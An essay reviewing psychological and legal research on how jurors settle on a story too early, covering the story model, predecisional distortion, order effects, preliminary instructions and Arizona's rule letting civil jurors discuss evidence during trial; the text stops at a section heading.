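# Trial procedures meant to keep jurors from settling on a story too early

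## How jurors form a story, and four procedures that might delay it

A jury in an American civil trial hears two accounts of the same events, one after the other, and chooses between them. Judges tell jurors not to choose until both sides have finished, but this is hard because people start explaining evidence to themselves while they are still hearing it. An explanation that a juror adopts on the first day can affect how she interprets what she hears on the third. Early commitment means settling on a verdict, or on the story behind it, before hearing all the evidence and argument, so that later material has less effect than it should.

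Four trial procedures might delay jurors' early commitment to a story or help to correct it: letting jurors take notes, letting them put written questions to witnesses, having the judge explain the law before the evidence starts as well as after it ends, and letting jurors discuss the evidence with one another during recesses. Courts had long forbidden such discussions when Arizona allowed them in civil trials in 1995. Researchers have tested all four procedures, and their results disagree, above all on discussion. The problem also has a newer form in AI debate, a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed person or model picks one, possibly before the losing side has made its best point.

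### The order of a trial

Arizona is a convenient example because its civil rules set out the order of a trial. Under Rule 40, which the Arizona Supreme Court's *Order Amending the Arizona Rules of Civil Procedure and Related Provisions* (2016) brought into force in January 2017, the judge gives preliminary instructions as soon as the jurors are sworn in. The plaintiff (the party suing) then makes an opening statement, followed by the defendant. An opening statement only outlines the evidence to come, and Arizona judges tell jurors that it is not itself evidence.

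The plaintiff's witnesses testify next, and the defence may cross-examine each of them. The defendant then presents its own witnesses, and the plaintiff may answer with rebuttal evidence. After that, the lawyers make their closing arguments, and the side with the burden of proof (normally the plaintiff) speaks first and last. The judge gives final instructions on the law just before or just after the closing arguments. The jurors retire to deliberate only after they have heard both the arguments and the instructions.

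Jurors may settle on a story early at several points in a trial. The plaintiff's opening statement gives them their first connected account of the case, and they then hear, perhaps for days, evidence that the plaintiff's lawyers chose to support it. Cross-examination can weaken that account but seldom replaces it with another. A defendant may also postpone its opening statement until the plaintiff's evidence has closed, so that the jury hears the plaintiff's whole case without a rival story. Traditionally, the judge explains the law only at the end, so jurors hear all the evidence before they are told what to listen for.

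### The story model

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the best-known account of how jurors get from testimony to a verdict. Their story model has three steps. A juror first builds a story by picking out pieces of testimony, filling the gaps with what she knows about how people behave, and linking the result into a causal chain of motives, acts and consequences. She also learns what the law requires for each possible verdict. Finally, she chooses the verdict that best fits her story. In this model, the weight she gives a piece of evidence depends on its place in the story, so she does not weigh each piece separately and add up the total.

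Suppose a woman slips on a wet floor in a garden centre, breaks her wrist and sues. Her lawyer says in the opening statement that the staff ignored a leaking tap all morning. The first witness, a former employee, testifies that he complained about the tap twice. By lunch a juror has a workable story about a careless shop and an injured customer.

The next day the manager testifies that a worker mopped the aisle and put out a warning cone ten minutes before the fall. A juror with no story yet might take the cone as a sign of reasonable care, but one who already has a story about a careless shop can easily fit the cone into it, by taking it as proof that the staff knew about the leak or by supposing that somebody put it there afterwards. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion, which means interpreting new evidence as more favourable to the side one already leans towards than one otherwise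 would. Then the judge explains that the shop is liable only if its staff knew, or should have known, about the water and failed to take reasonable steps. The timing of the cone may now decide the case, but a juror who thought it unimportant when the manager testified may not remember it well.

Under the model, an early story can be correct, and a juror who drops a provisional story when the evidence turns against it has done her job well. The problem arises when a juror no longer revises her story in response to the evidence.

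### The passive juror and the Arizona reform

The traditional safeguard was to have jurors listen without asking questions or discussing the case with each other during the trial, and to instruct them to keep an open mind. Early jurors were more active. Dann's *"Learning Lessons" and "Speaking Rights"* (1993) traces the change from medieval England, where the sheriff summoned neighbours because they knew something about the dispute, and where jurors investigated the facts and talked to the parties before trial. Even after courts came to rely on sworn witnesses, jurors kept questioning them without asking the judge's permission. Jurors became passive mainly with the arrival of professional trial lawyers and the rules of evidence that grew up around them.

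Michael Dann, a trial judge in Phoenix, wrote to change the practice he described. He set out what he called the "legal model" of the juror as an empty vessel who records everything accurately, considers all of it, and suspends judgment until the end. He found no research that supported this model. The studies he collected suggested that jurors shape evidence into a plausible story drawn from their own experience, and often form definite opinions before the evidence is over, despite the judge's instructions. His article is an advocate's survey and reports no experiment of its own, but it reasonably argues that if jurors are going to interpret evidence as it arrives, courts might as well help them do it properly.

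Dann reviewed several aids for jurors, including note-taking, questions put through the judge, and preliminary instructions that cover the substance of the law. He also proposed letting jurors discuss the evidence as it came in, provided the judge first told them to withhold any decision on the outcome. This idea had attracted little attention. He asked for field tests with control groups.

He got the chance in Arizona, where he chaired the state supreme court's Committee on More Effective Use of Juries. Its members were trial and appellate judges, lawyers, court administrators and former jurors. According to Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues (2003), in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, the committee drew on educational and psychological research and consulted people who had served on juries. Its 1994 report, *Jurors: The Power of 12*, made 55 recommendations, 28 of them about trial procedure.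 The rule changes followed in 1995.

Notes and written questions caused little controversy. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman (2002) explain in *Speaking rights* that case law going back to the 1800s had left both to the trial judge's discretion, and that many Arizona judges had allowed them for years. But no jurisdiction explicitly permitted jurors' discussion during the trial, appellate courts had condemned it in criminal cases, and almost nobody had studied it. The committee wanted it for both civil and criminal trials, but the Arizona Supreme Court adopted it only for civil trials.

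These changes were mainly meant to improve comprehension. The court endorsed the goal of trials that are "more educational and less adversarial". The committee gave four reasons for permitting discussion, which Diamond and colleagues reproduce. First, discussion would improve understanding. Second, jurors could raise questions and share impressions while these were fresh. Third, a juror's tentative judgments might surface, so that the group could test them. Fourth, jurors with a proper outlet would be less likely to form cliques or hold furtive conversations. Only the third reason bears directly on early commitment.

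The case for letting jurors take notes was similar elsewhere. In *Summary Opinion*, a 1997 ruling on CounselStack, Oklahoma's Court of Criminal Appeals named four benefits: closer attention, more reliable memory, fewer requests to hear the transcript again, and better morale. Preventing early commitment was not among them. *Let Jurors Talk*, an article on military trials, likewise gives comprehension as the essential purpose of the reforms made there. Preventing early commitment was therefore not the designers' first concern for most of these procedures, and a procedure that fails to prevent it could still be worth having.

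### What each procedure allows

Arizona judges, using model wording from the State Bar of Arizona's *Preliminary Instructions* (2020), tell jurors that they may take notes on pads the court provides, but not on phones or laptops. Jurors may take their notes out of the courtroom during recesses and use them in discussions with other jurors and in deliberation. At other times they keep their notes to themselves. The judge warns them not to let writing distract them from the testimony, and not to let another juror's notes override their own memory. After the verdict, court staff collect and destroy the notes.

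Notes might preserve a fact that doesn't fit a juror's story, such as when the cone went out. But the juror decides what to write down, and if she already leans one way, she may leave that fact out.

A juror with a question writes it down unsigned and gives it to the courtroom assistant, if possible before the witness leaves the stand. The judge and lawyers then discuss it, and the lawyers may object on the record while the jury is out of the room. The judge holds it to the same legal standards as a lawyer's question. If the judge allows it, the judge asks the witness, or answers it if it was meant for the court. If the judge rejects it, the jurors hear nothing more about it, and they have instructions not to guess why or what the witness would have said. A judge may limit or forbid juror questions for good cause.

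On the story model, letting jurors question witnesses is appealing because a witness can fill a gap that a juror would otherwise fill with a guess. But the juror's own story may determine which gaps she notices.

Preliminary instructions vary much more from one courtroom to the next. Arizona requires them to cover the jurors' duties and conduct, the order of the trial, the procedure for written questions, and the elementary legal principles of the case. Most of the sixteen model instructions are procedural. They explain what counts as evidence, how to judge a witness's credibility, and why jurors must not look things up on the internet. The fourteenth is left mostly blank for the judge to state the claims, the defences, and the elements of each (the separate facts a party must prove). The State Bar of Arizona notes that without such a statement, jurors may not see why certain evidence matters.

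*The Power of 12* had recommended more detailed instructions that would name the parties, describe the incident in specific terms, set out the elements of the claims and the expected defences, and define technical words, with a glossary in complicated cases. Instructions like these, which state what each side has to prove, are called "substantive". They carry a practical risk because the parties may still be arguing about the law when the trial starts, and some of those arguments can't be settled until the evidence is in. Arizona deals with this by telling jurors to disregard a preliminary instruction if it differs from a final one.

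In the story model, a substantive preliminary instruction moves the second step ahead of the first, so the juror knows the verdict categories before she has a story to match with them. It is not obvious whether this delays her decision. She may listen for the facts that separate one verdict from the other, but she may also have what she needs to reach a verdict on the first day.

The discussion rule was originally Rule 39(f) of the Arizona Rules of Civil Procedure. It kept the old ban on jurors talking to anyone about the trial while they were separated, but it let them discuss the evidence among themselves in the jury room during recesses, when all of them were present, so long as they "reserve judgment about the outcome of the case until deliberations commence". Seven members of an eight-person civil jury therefore could not discuss a witness while the eighth was out of the room. The judge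 could limit or prohibit these discussions for good cause.

The standard instruction from the 1990s, which Diamond and colleagues print in full, told jurors that they could talk about the witnesses, the testimony and the exhibits, but told them "not to discuss or make up your minds about" who should win. The 2020 wording keeps the conditions on where jurors may talk and who must be present, but tells them not to form final opinions about any fact, or about the outcome, before they have heard everything. It is broader than the old instruction because it covers individual facts, but looser because it no longer expressly tells jurors not to talk about who should win. The ban on "final" opinions is also hard to enforce, both for a judge who is not in the room and for the juror who holds the opinion.

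In theory, discussion would let jurors correct each other's mistakes. A juror who misunderstands a witness in the morning may misread everything that depends on that testimony, but another juror could explain what the witness meant that afternoon. Opponents feared that these discussions would make jurors less willing to change their minds.

### Where courts allow them now

Arizona's civil rules provide for all four procedures. Rule 39(f) became Rule 40(h)(1)(B) in 2017 with no change in substance. In the state's criminal trials, jurors may take notes and submit written questions under the rules in *Part VI · Trial*. The note-taking rules reflect this difference between civil and criminal trials. The civil rule gives jurors access to their notes during recesses, "discussions" and deliberations, while the criminal rule omits discussions.

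Indiana has gone further. Rule 20 of the Indiana Jury Rules, *Preliminary Instructions*, requires judges to explain the issues for trial and the burdens of proof to jurors before opening statements. Judges must also tell jurors that they may take notes, submit written questions and discuss the evidence during recesses. The conditions on discussion closely follow Arizona's, but the rule expressly includes alternate jurors and has no exception for good cause. It also applies to criminal trials. In the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Weatherspoon v. State* (2009), a man appealing a robbery conviction challenged how the judge had instructed the jury under the rule. A separate opinion in the Indiana Supreme Court pointed to a conflict between the discussion rule and a criminal statute on the warnings judges must give jurors, and urged the court to provide guidance.

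Judges also now have more freedom over when they instruct jurors on the law. Rule 26 of the Indiana Jury Rules, *Final Instructions*, lets the judge give some or all of the final instructions before closing arguments, and jurors keep a written copy while they deliberate.

Note-taking remains the least contentious of the four. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 24.1*, for instance, requires judges in criminal trials to tell jurors that they may take notes and to supply the materials. Military jurors may also take notes and question witnesses. Letting jurors submit written questions for witnesses has met more resistance. According to the ABA Journal's *Breaking Barriers*, a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) proposed that civil jurors "should ordinarily" be able to ask them, but disputes among its members led it to list situations in which judges should not allow them.

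The American Bar Association's *Principles for Juries and Jury Trials* (2023) let the judge decide whether to allow discussion in civil cases, considering the length of the trial, the complexity of the issues and the makeup of the jury. The principles bind no court, but they are the closest thing to a national statement of good practice. Their position on discussion is drawn in substance from Arizona's rule and from case law. Some of the people who worked on the principles also worked on the reform or its evaluation. Dann, Diamond and Munsterman are listed as project members in the *Principles for Juries and Jury Trials* (2005), and Diamond and Hannaford-Agor sat on the commission that revised them. This overlap is natural in a small field, but it means that the association's endorsement is not independent.

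According to the American Bar Association, judges in Massachusetts and Mississippi must still, in most cases, tell jurors not to discuss the evidence until they deliberate. Massachusetts makes an exception for civil trials in which every party consents.

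## Laboratory measures of how early jurors lean

To find out whether a trial procedure delays early commitment, researchers need a way to detect that commitment. They cannot stop a real trial after each witness to ask the jurors who is winning, so they interrupt mock jurors, who decide a simulated case in a laboratory or online. Much of what psychologists know about early leanings comes from this method.

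### Rating the evidence piece by piece

Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo of Cornell University published a much-cited study in 2001, using a method from research on how shoppers choose between products. According to Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), participants read a packet with the background to a case, the opening arguments and the witnesses' affidavits (sworn written statements). As they read, they marked which party each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end. After the last piece, they chose a verdict without looking back.

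A rating alone is not enough to identify distortion, because some evidence really does favour one party. Researchers also need to know how people who aren't leaning either way rate the same evidence. *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence* (Marshall, 2015), a master's thesis that used the same kind of questions, got this baseline from 106 people recruited online. They rated the six pieces of evidence that the mock jurors would see, but each piece came with a different crime and a different accused person, so they had no leading side to favour. If these people rate a witness at 5 on a nine-point scale from innocence to guilt, and a juror who leans towards guilt rates the same witness at 6, the juror has distorted the testimony by one point.

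Carlson and Russo tested 126 students on a civil case and 122 on a criminal one, then repeated the procedure with 148 prospective jurors at the Kenosha County courthouse in Wisconsin. Among the students, 75 per cent distorted the evidence at least somewhat towards the verdict they favoured at the time, compared with 85 per cent of the prospective jurors, whose distortion was about twice as large. The more confident people were in their leading verdict, the more they distorted the evidence.

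Even if leanings had no effect, random variation in the ratings would make about half of the participants look biased towards the side they favoured, so the 75 per cent should be compared with 50 per cent rather than zero.

Some of the pattern might also come from attitudes people already held. Someone who distrusts companies may lean towards an injured customer and also rate each witness as helpful to her, even if the leaning didn't cause the ratings. Carlson and Russo thought the prospective jurors distorted the evidence more than the students did because they arrived with stronger beliefs. An experimenter has to create the leaning to rule this explanation out.

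Marshall had 301 online participants judge a man accused of embezzling from his employer. One piece of evidence pointed strongly to guilt, one strongly to innocence, and four were neutral. Half of the participants saw the strong evidence of guilt first and the strong evidence of innocence last, and the other half saw the reverse. They distorted the evidence towards whichever side the opening piece supported, whether or not they knew which side had supplied it. Since Marshall assigned the order at random, prior attitudes can't explain the difference. Marshall had worried that the Cornell study might have exaggerated the distortion because its evidence was ambiguous and didn't clearly favour either party, but the distortion also appeared in this study, which included strong evidence for each side.

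### The warning against hasty opinions

Before reading anything, Carlson and Russo's participants watched a 20-minute video that Wisconsin showed to its prospective jurors, which told them not to reach "hasty opinions or conclusions". Most still distorted the evidence. A single official warning before the case begins is therefore not enough to prevent predecisional distortion.

The video's warning against jumping to conclusions might still reduce the distortion. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reported that the experimenters showed the video to all of the students, so nobody can tell whether the distortion would have been larger without it. The procedure also worked against the warning, because participants had to mark a leading verdict as they read each affidavit.

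Carlson and Russo suggested that judges might tell jurors to avoid even a slight leaning until they had heard everything. They cited unpublished evidence that people can avoid the bias, or greatly reduce it, once they know about it. Carlson told HealthDay (2001) that explaining to jurors how a tentative leaning affects what they hear next might help. He suspected that people distort evidence because they want it all to fit together as one story, though he admitted that nobody was clear about the mechanism. Howard Nations, a Houston trial lawyer whom HealthDay also interviewed, doubted that an instruction would change much, because in his experience jurors have their own version of the case by the end of the first witness. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (2016), a paper on medical diagnosis, reviews research in which distortion appears to persist even when experimenters pay people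 to be accurate.

### How a slight lean can change the result

In the earlier example of the customer who slipped in the garden centre, each piece of evidence can be scored from −4 (strongly for the shop) to +4 (strongly for the customer). People with no leaning give scores that add up to −1, a narrow win for the shop. A juror might score the first piece as they do, but then shift each later score by half a point towards whichever side is ahead.

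| Evidence, in the order she hears it | Score with no leaning | Her score | Her running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee complained about the tap | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The leak was small | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Another customer saw water that morning | +1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| The injured customer's shoes had worn soles | −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| The shop had no cleaning schedule | +1 | +1.5 | +3 |
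| A worker mopped the aisle and put out a cone | −2 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

She finds for the customer by 1.5 points, although each of her scores is off by at most half a point. If she hears the same evidence in the opposite order, starting with the cone, the shop takes the lead immediately, every half-point error favors it, and she finishes at −3.5.

The arithmetic is only an illustration. Under the story model, jurors don't add up scores, and Carlson and Russo found that distortion grew with confidence, whereas this juror's stays the same. Distortion also favours whichever side is currently leading, so a late piece of evidence strong enough to put the shop ahead would make her start distorting in the shop's favour.

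There is less evidence that distortion changes verdicts. HealthDay reported that distortion "greatly influenced the outcome" of the Cornell experiments but gave no figure. In Marshall's experiment, participants' ratings of the evidence correlated with their verdicts, but the verdicts did not depend on which strong piece of evidence came first. About 74 per cent of participants acquitted, and Marshall thought this reluctance to convict might have hidden an effect.

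Experimenters have had more success influencing shoppers. Marshall describes a 2006 study in which Carlson and colleagues asked people to choose between two similarly attractive backpacks. Putting one backpack's strong point first made people more likely to choose it, and they also played down the rival's strong point when it came up fourth. In another study, Russo and colleagues used the order of information to get more people to choose a product that was worse by their own earlier ratings. But a juror in a criminal case who is torn between two stories is supposed to acquit, whereas a torn shopper has no such default. An early lean towards guilt may therefore distort many ratings without producing a conviction.

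### Evidence in story order

When Pennington and Hastie tested their story model, their interviews showed that people who chose different verdicts had constructed different stories. In a memory test, people were also more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including sentences that had never been in the evidence. But Pennington and Hastie (1987) acknowledged in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that people might choose a verdict first and then make up a story to justify it. To show that stories cause verdicts, they had to make one story easier to construct and see whether the verdicts changed.

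They played 130 students a tape summarising a real murder trial in 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. In story order, a side's sentences followed the events as they had happened. In witness order, they came as the witnesses had given them at the original trial, with the chronology jumbled. The prosecution always went first. The students then chose between murder and not guilty, and these are the percentages who chose murder:

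| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the evidence within each side changed the conviction rate by up to 47 percentage points. The students were most confident in their verdicts when both sides told their story in order, a result Pennington and Hastie had not predicted.

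The prosecution spoke first in all four groups, but more than two-thirds of the students sided with the defence when only its story was easy to follow. This complicates the idea that jurors simply hold on to whatever they hear first.

At a real trial, witnesses can seldom testify in story order, but a lawyer can give an opening statement in that order. Wells and colleagues tested the timing of the defence's opening statement in 1985 and found that mock jurors were more likely to acquit when they heard it early.

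### First or last

A primacy effect is the extra influence of what people hear first, and a recency effect is the extra influence of what they hear last. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that the same material could produce either one. They edited the transcript of a damages suit over a defective vaporizer and grouped the plaintiff's material together, according to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*. They reasoned that persuasion should work much like memory. They predicted that when two messages follow each other without a break, the first will interfere with the second and persuade people more, according to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*.

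Changing Minds' *Recency Effect* reports that the effect of speaking order depended on timing. When participants heard the two sides back to back and gave their judgment a week later, the first side had more influence. When there was a delay between the two sides and participants gave their judgment immediately after the second, the second side had more. Forgetting is a plausible explanation. A juror who hears the defence a week after the plaintiff and decides right away remembers the defence's argument better. If she hears both on the same day and decides a week later, her memory of both has faded, so the second argument is no longer fresher.

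A long trial looks more like the arrangement that favoured the last speaker, because days may pass between the plaintiff's main evidence and the defendant's, and jurors start deliberating soon after the closing arguments. Jurors may forget parts of an early story unless they have been using it to interpret the rest of the evidence.

Later experiments have not settled whether primacy or recency is stronger in court. D. C. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, thought that earlier researchers had found recency because they simulated courtrooms badly. His experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial, and mock jurors returned the most guilty verdicts when the strongest incriminating witnesses and testimony came first. Engel, Timme and Glöckner found the opposite in 2020. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) reports that 32 per cent of their participants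 convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and the exonerating evidence last, against 40 per cent when the order was balanced. The three researchers found no support for their expectation that an early leaning would strengthen primacy.

The size of the effect varies too. In a 2002 experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, reversing the order of a strong prosecution case and a weak defence moved the average estimate of guilt only from 72 to 75 per cent.

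### When asking for a leaning changes it

Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers question people. Carlson and Russo's participants had to say repeatedly which side was ahead. Some may have had no leaning until they were asked, and others may have tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared two ways of asking people how likely a defendant is to be guilty. They gave 159 participants a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose convictions for murdering her two sons were overturned in 2003. The case had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

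Participants who answered after every piece of evidence gave an average final estimate of 67 per cent when the prosecution went last and 48 per cent when the defence did, and their verdicts also shifted. Order made no significant difference among those who answered after each set. Qiao and Lagnado then asked a new group to rate the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once, and again found no significant effect of order. The last side gained an advantage only when participants had to rate its evidence one piece at a time.

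The researchers also checked whether participants updated their estimates of guilt sensibly. Participants said how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if innocent. Bayes' rule combines those answers with the previous estimate of guilt to give the estimate a consistent person would reach next. Participants who answered after every piece of evidence stayed fairly close to the estimates Bayes' rule gave.

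Checking whether jurors follow Bayes' rule can't detect predecisional distortion, because a juror can apply the rule perfectly to distorted numbers. A juror who puts guilt at 60 per cent gives it odds of 3 to 2. If she thinks a medical finding is twice as likely under guilt as under innocence, the rule doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If her leaning makes the same finding look four times as likely, the rule takes her to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

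Asking for a rating of guilt partway through the evidence can affect the judgement of legal professionals too. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. Half of each summary pointed to guilt and half to innocence. All four groups gave more weight to the half they read last. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the order moved the average final rating by 0.21 among lay people and 0.14 among judges, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When participants also rated guilt after the first half, their final ratings moved further towards the second half. Most participants read the summaries at home, in paper booklets, so nobody could check the order in which they read. But the researchers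 found both effects again in psychology students they supervised in a laboratory.

A single interim rating changed the final ratings in the Polish study, but Qiao and Lagnado found no effect of order among people who gave one interim rating between the two sides. By contrast, Wojciechowski and colleagues report that in an experiment Yearsley and Pothos published in 2016, people who had to judge guilt more often along the way were less likely to move from their initial belief. Frequent questions seem able either to fix an opinion in place or to give later evidence more influence, and no one has worked out when each happens. Carlson and Russo's percentages could therefore be too high or too low for jurors who give no interim ratings.

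Real jurors may sometimes ask each other's opinions during the trial. A juror who tells another over lunch that she believed the morning's witness has also made an interim judgment, in front of someone who may remember it.

Experimenters can keep their questions from influencing the result by asking for a verdict only once, at the end, and varying the order or the procedure between groups. Pennington and Hastie did this, so their questions cannot have created the 47-point difference. But a single verdict does not show when a juror made up her mind, because a juror who settled on the first day may give the same answer as one who waited until the last.

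## Mock-jury experiments on preliminary instructions

In most experiments on preliminary instructions, every group of mock jurors sees or hears the same trial, but some groups get the judge's explanation of the law before the evidence and others get it afterwards. The researchers then compare the groups' memories and final verdicts. They seldom ask for a verdict before the end, so few of these experiments measured how early jurors committed to one. Researchers had reasons to expect that hearing the law first might either delay or hasten that commitment.

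### A frame or a template

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Five Methods of Instructing the Jury*, a report to the US National Institute of Justice, Hastie collected the arguments for and against early instruction before testing it himself. Supporters thought it would work like a table of contents, letting jurors file each piece of evidence under the legal question it bears on. One trial judge compared the usual practice to sending an assistant into a hardware store and telling him which tool to look for only after he has come out. Some supporters also believed that jurors decide after the first few witnesses anyway, and might as well know the law when they do. Hastie thought they were wrong about how jurors decide. Even if they were right, their argument would support better-informed early decisions rather than fewer of them.

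Hastie, however, worried that jurors may keep an open mind partly because they don't yet know the verdict categories. Experiments on reasoning had found that people who have settled on a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that confirms it. The prosecution goes first in a criminal trial, so jurors who already know the definition of the crime may start fitting the prosecution's evidence to it. Hastie also noted that jurors who concentrate on legal points may miss other things, and that jurors given the same list might all listen for the same points and so have less to tell each other in deliberation.

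In the garden-centre case, suppose the judge gives the test for liability (what the staff knew or should have known, and whether they took reasonable steps) at the start. One juror hears about the complaints on the first day, concludes that the staff knew, and notices that she has heard nothing yet about what they did, so she is ready for the manager's testimony about the mop and the cone. Another juror, given the same instruction, hears that day that the shop had no cleaning schedule and takes this as the failure to take reasonable steps. She has now answered every question in the test from the plaintiff's evidence alone, before the shop has called a witness.

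A memory test can't distinguish jurors who use preliminary instructions to settle on a story too early from those who wait, because both may remember the evidence well. Experimenters have to ask for verdicts as the trial goes on, or use a case that the defence ought to win, where jurors who settle too early will tend to reach the wrong verdict.

### The elements of a claim

The clearest evidence that preliminary instructions give jurors a frame comes from civil cases. In *Juror Competence in Civil Trials*, ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1993) played a recorded tort trial (a civil claim over a wrongful injury) to 48 jury-eligible adults. The trial had four versions, with either highly or moderately technical evidence and with substantive instructions either before or after that evidence. Some of the four plaintiffs had much stronger claims than others, so the researchers could check whether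 jurors' awards matched the strength of the claims.

Jurors distinguished clearly among four plaintiffs with injuries of differing severity when they heard the law first, but not when they heard it afterwards. *The Effects of Timing and Type of Judge's Instructions and Jurors' Beliefs* (Goldstein, 1997), a master's thesis that reviews this research, reports that jurors who heard the law last awarded slightly more to the least injured plaintiff than to the most severely injured one.

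Jurors who heard the law first were also better at recognising statements from the trial and rejecting statements that had never been in it. They cited more legally relevant evidence and fewer personal opinions when explaining their decisions so, in terms of the story model, they had built their stories from more accurate and relevant information.

Part of the memory result may have arisen because jurors who heard the law last listened to legal instructions between the evidence and the memory test, which could have interfered with their recall. Hastie had made the same objection to an earlier experiment. He also described a 1977 study by Elwork, Sales and Alfini, who gave instructions before a videotaped trial, after it, or both, and found no reliable effect on what jurors remembered of it. The awards are better evidence than the memory scores, though they come from only about two dozen people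 on each side of the comparison. ForsterLee and colleagues measured comprehension and final awards, so their results do not establish when jurors made up their minds.

In *Nominal and interactive groups*, Bourgeois, Horowitz and colleagues (1995) extended the design in two studies. In the first, mock jurors heard the substantive instructions before the evidence, after it, at both points or not at all. Some then deliberated and others decided alone. Among those who decided alone, jurors who had heard the instructions first again gave different awards to different plaintiffs. Jurors who heard them only afterwards did not, whether they decided alone or deliberated. Deliberation improved recall of the evidence only for jurors who had heard the instructions first.

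Hearing the law first also led to higher awards. Goldstein explains that the evidence favoured the plaintiffs, so the higher awards could mean that jurors understood the case better, or that they leaned towards the side that spoke first.

In the second study, the evidence favoured the defence. Jurors who had heard the law first correctly sided with the defence when the witnesses used simpler language, but sided with the plaintiff when the testimony was technical. Bourgeois and colleagues concluded that the difficult evidence had led these jurors to search for support for the plaintiff's claims. Goldstein reports that the researchers called this a "proplaintiff confirmatory bias".

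This reversal is the strongest sign in these experiments that jurors can use an instruction as a template. The listed elements are what the plaintiff has to prove, and the plaintiff's witnesses usually testify first. Jurors who understand the defence's expert can then reject an element they had accepted, but those who can't follow the testimony may be left with the plaintiff's claims and whatever seemed to support them.

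But the bias may not have arisen early. Jurors who understood little of either side's evidence might have stayed undecided until the end and then relied on the claims the judge had described. Interim verdicts could have distinguished between these explanations, but Bourgeois and colleagues mainly measured final decisions and recall. The 1993 experiment was unlikely to reveal the bias because it mainly tested whether jurors could tell four plaintiffs apart, and a juror who favours all four can still rank them correctly.

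### The presumption of innocence

In 1979, Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman studied instructions on the requirements of proof in a criminal trial, where jurors must presume the defendant innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. They showed college students a one-hour videotaped trial and gave the instructions before it, after it or not at all. Hastie reports that students who heard the instructions before the trial were much less likely to convict than either of the other groups.

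These students were less confident than the others that the defendant had done what the prosecution alleged, but they did not demand stronger proof. So the instruction seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence, which would explain why it had to come first. Jurors who don't hear about the presumption of innocence until all the witnesses have testified have already interpreted the testimony without it.

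Kassin and Wrightsman also measured early leanings by asking for verdicts during the trial. According to Goldstein, students who had heard the instructions first favoured innocence more throughout, while the other groups tended to presume guilt. This is good evidence that an early instruction can change which way jurors lean, but it's less clear that it makes them wait to decide, because a juror who presumed innocence until the evidence moved her would give the same interim answers as one who decided to acquit in the first ten minutes.

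All the groups were asked the interim questions, so the questions alone cannot have caused the difference between the groups. But mock jurors' wish to stay consistent with their earlier answers could have helped an initial difference last.

Later results on verdicts were less encouraging. In 1979 Hastie's team formed 53 six-person mock juries from volunteers in the jury pool of Middlesex County, Massachusetts. The juries watched a 90-minute re-enactment of an armed-robbery trial, with the original judge playing himself. All of them heard the usual instructions after the evidence. Some also received about fifteen minutes of instructions beforehand, on the elements of the crimes, the standard of proof, the presumption of innocence and how to assess a witness's credibility. Other juries tried aids such as notebooks or a written copy of the instructions.

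The early instructions had no reliable effect on verdicts. Hastie also found that they did not affect how far into deliberation each jury took its first vote, or how long it took for every member to state a preference. But these measures only show when jurors spoke up, and a juror may decide halfway through the film and say nothing until somebody calls for a vote.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It had only ten or eleven juries for each procedure, and about a third of the deliberations stopped at the end of the working day without a verdict or a declared deadlock. Hastie acknowledged that the statistical tests had little power. The early instructions did affect what jurors talked about. Jurors who heard them brought up the presumption of innocence almost twice as often as jurors under the other procedures. They were also less inclined to see their fellow jurors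 as biased than jurors who heard only the usual instructions, but so were jurors under all the other special procedures.

### Putting off the verdict

The psychologist Vicki Smith came closest to testing whether early instructions make jurors wait before deciding. In 1991 she compared mock jurors who heard the law before the evidence, after it, at both points or not at all. Verdicts did not differ between the groups. But according to Goldstein, jurors who heard the law both before and after the evidence were more likely to put off their verdict until the end of the trial. They were also better at applying legal definitions, such as the difference between first-degree and second-degree murder. Hearing the law early did not impair jurors' recall of the evidence, their understanding of the law or their decisions.

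The jurors who waited to decide had heard the instructions twice, so repetition may explain some of the improvement in how they applied the law. Repetition is less likely to explain the delay. That probably came from the instruction given beforehand, since an instruction given after the last witness cannot stop a juror from deciding during the testimony.

Smith's result supports the idea of a frame, but it concerns the choice of a verdict, which is the more visible part of early commitment. A juror who puts off her verdict may still have adopted a story. Carlson and Russo's participants distorted evidence in favour of verdicts they called tentative. A juror could therefore honestly report that she waited until the end to decide, even though she had judged most of the defence's case to be weaker than it was.

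The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of the international research, concludes that explaining the substantive law first improves comprehension and memory for the evidence. It adds that, despite concerns that this leads to premature verdicts, "there is no evidence that this is the case". That fairly describes Smith's experiment, but the other experiments offer less reassurance because most did not ask jurors when they decided. The errors that Bourgeois and colleagues found in technical cases would also be expected if jurors had filled in a template too soon, though they do not prove that this happened. Heuer and Penrod (1989), in *Instructing Jurors*, studied early instruction in real trials in Wisconsin.

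### Warnings about a misconception

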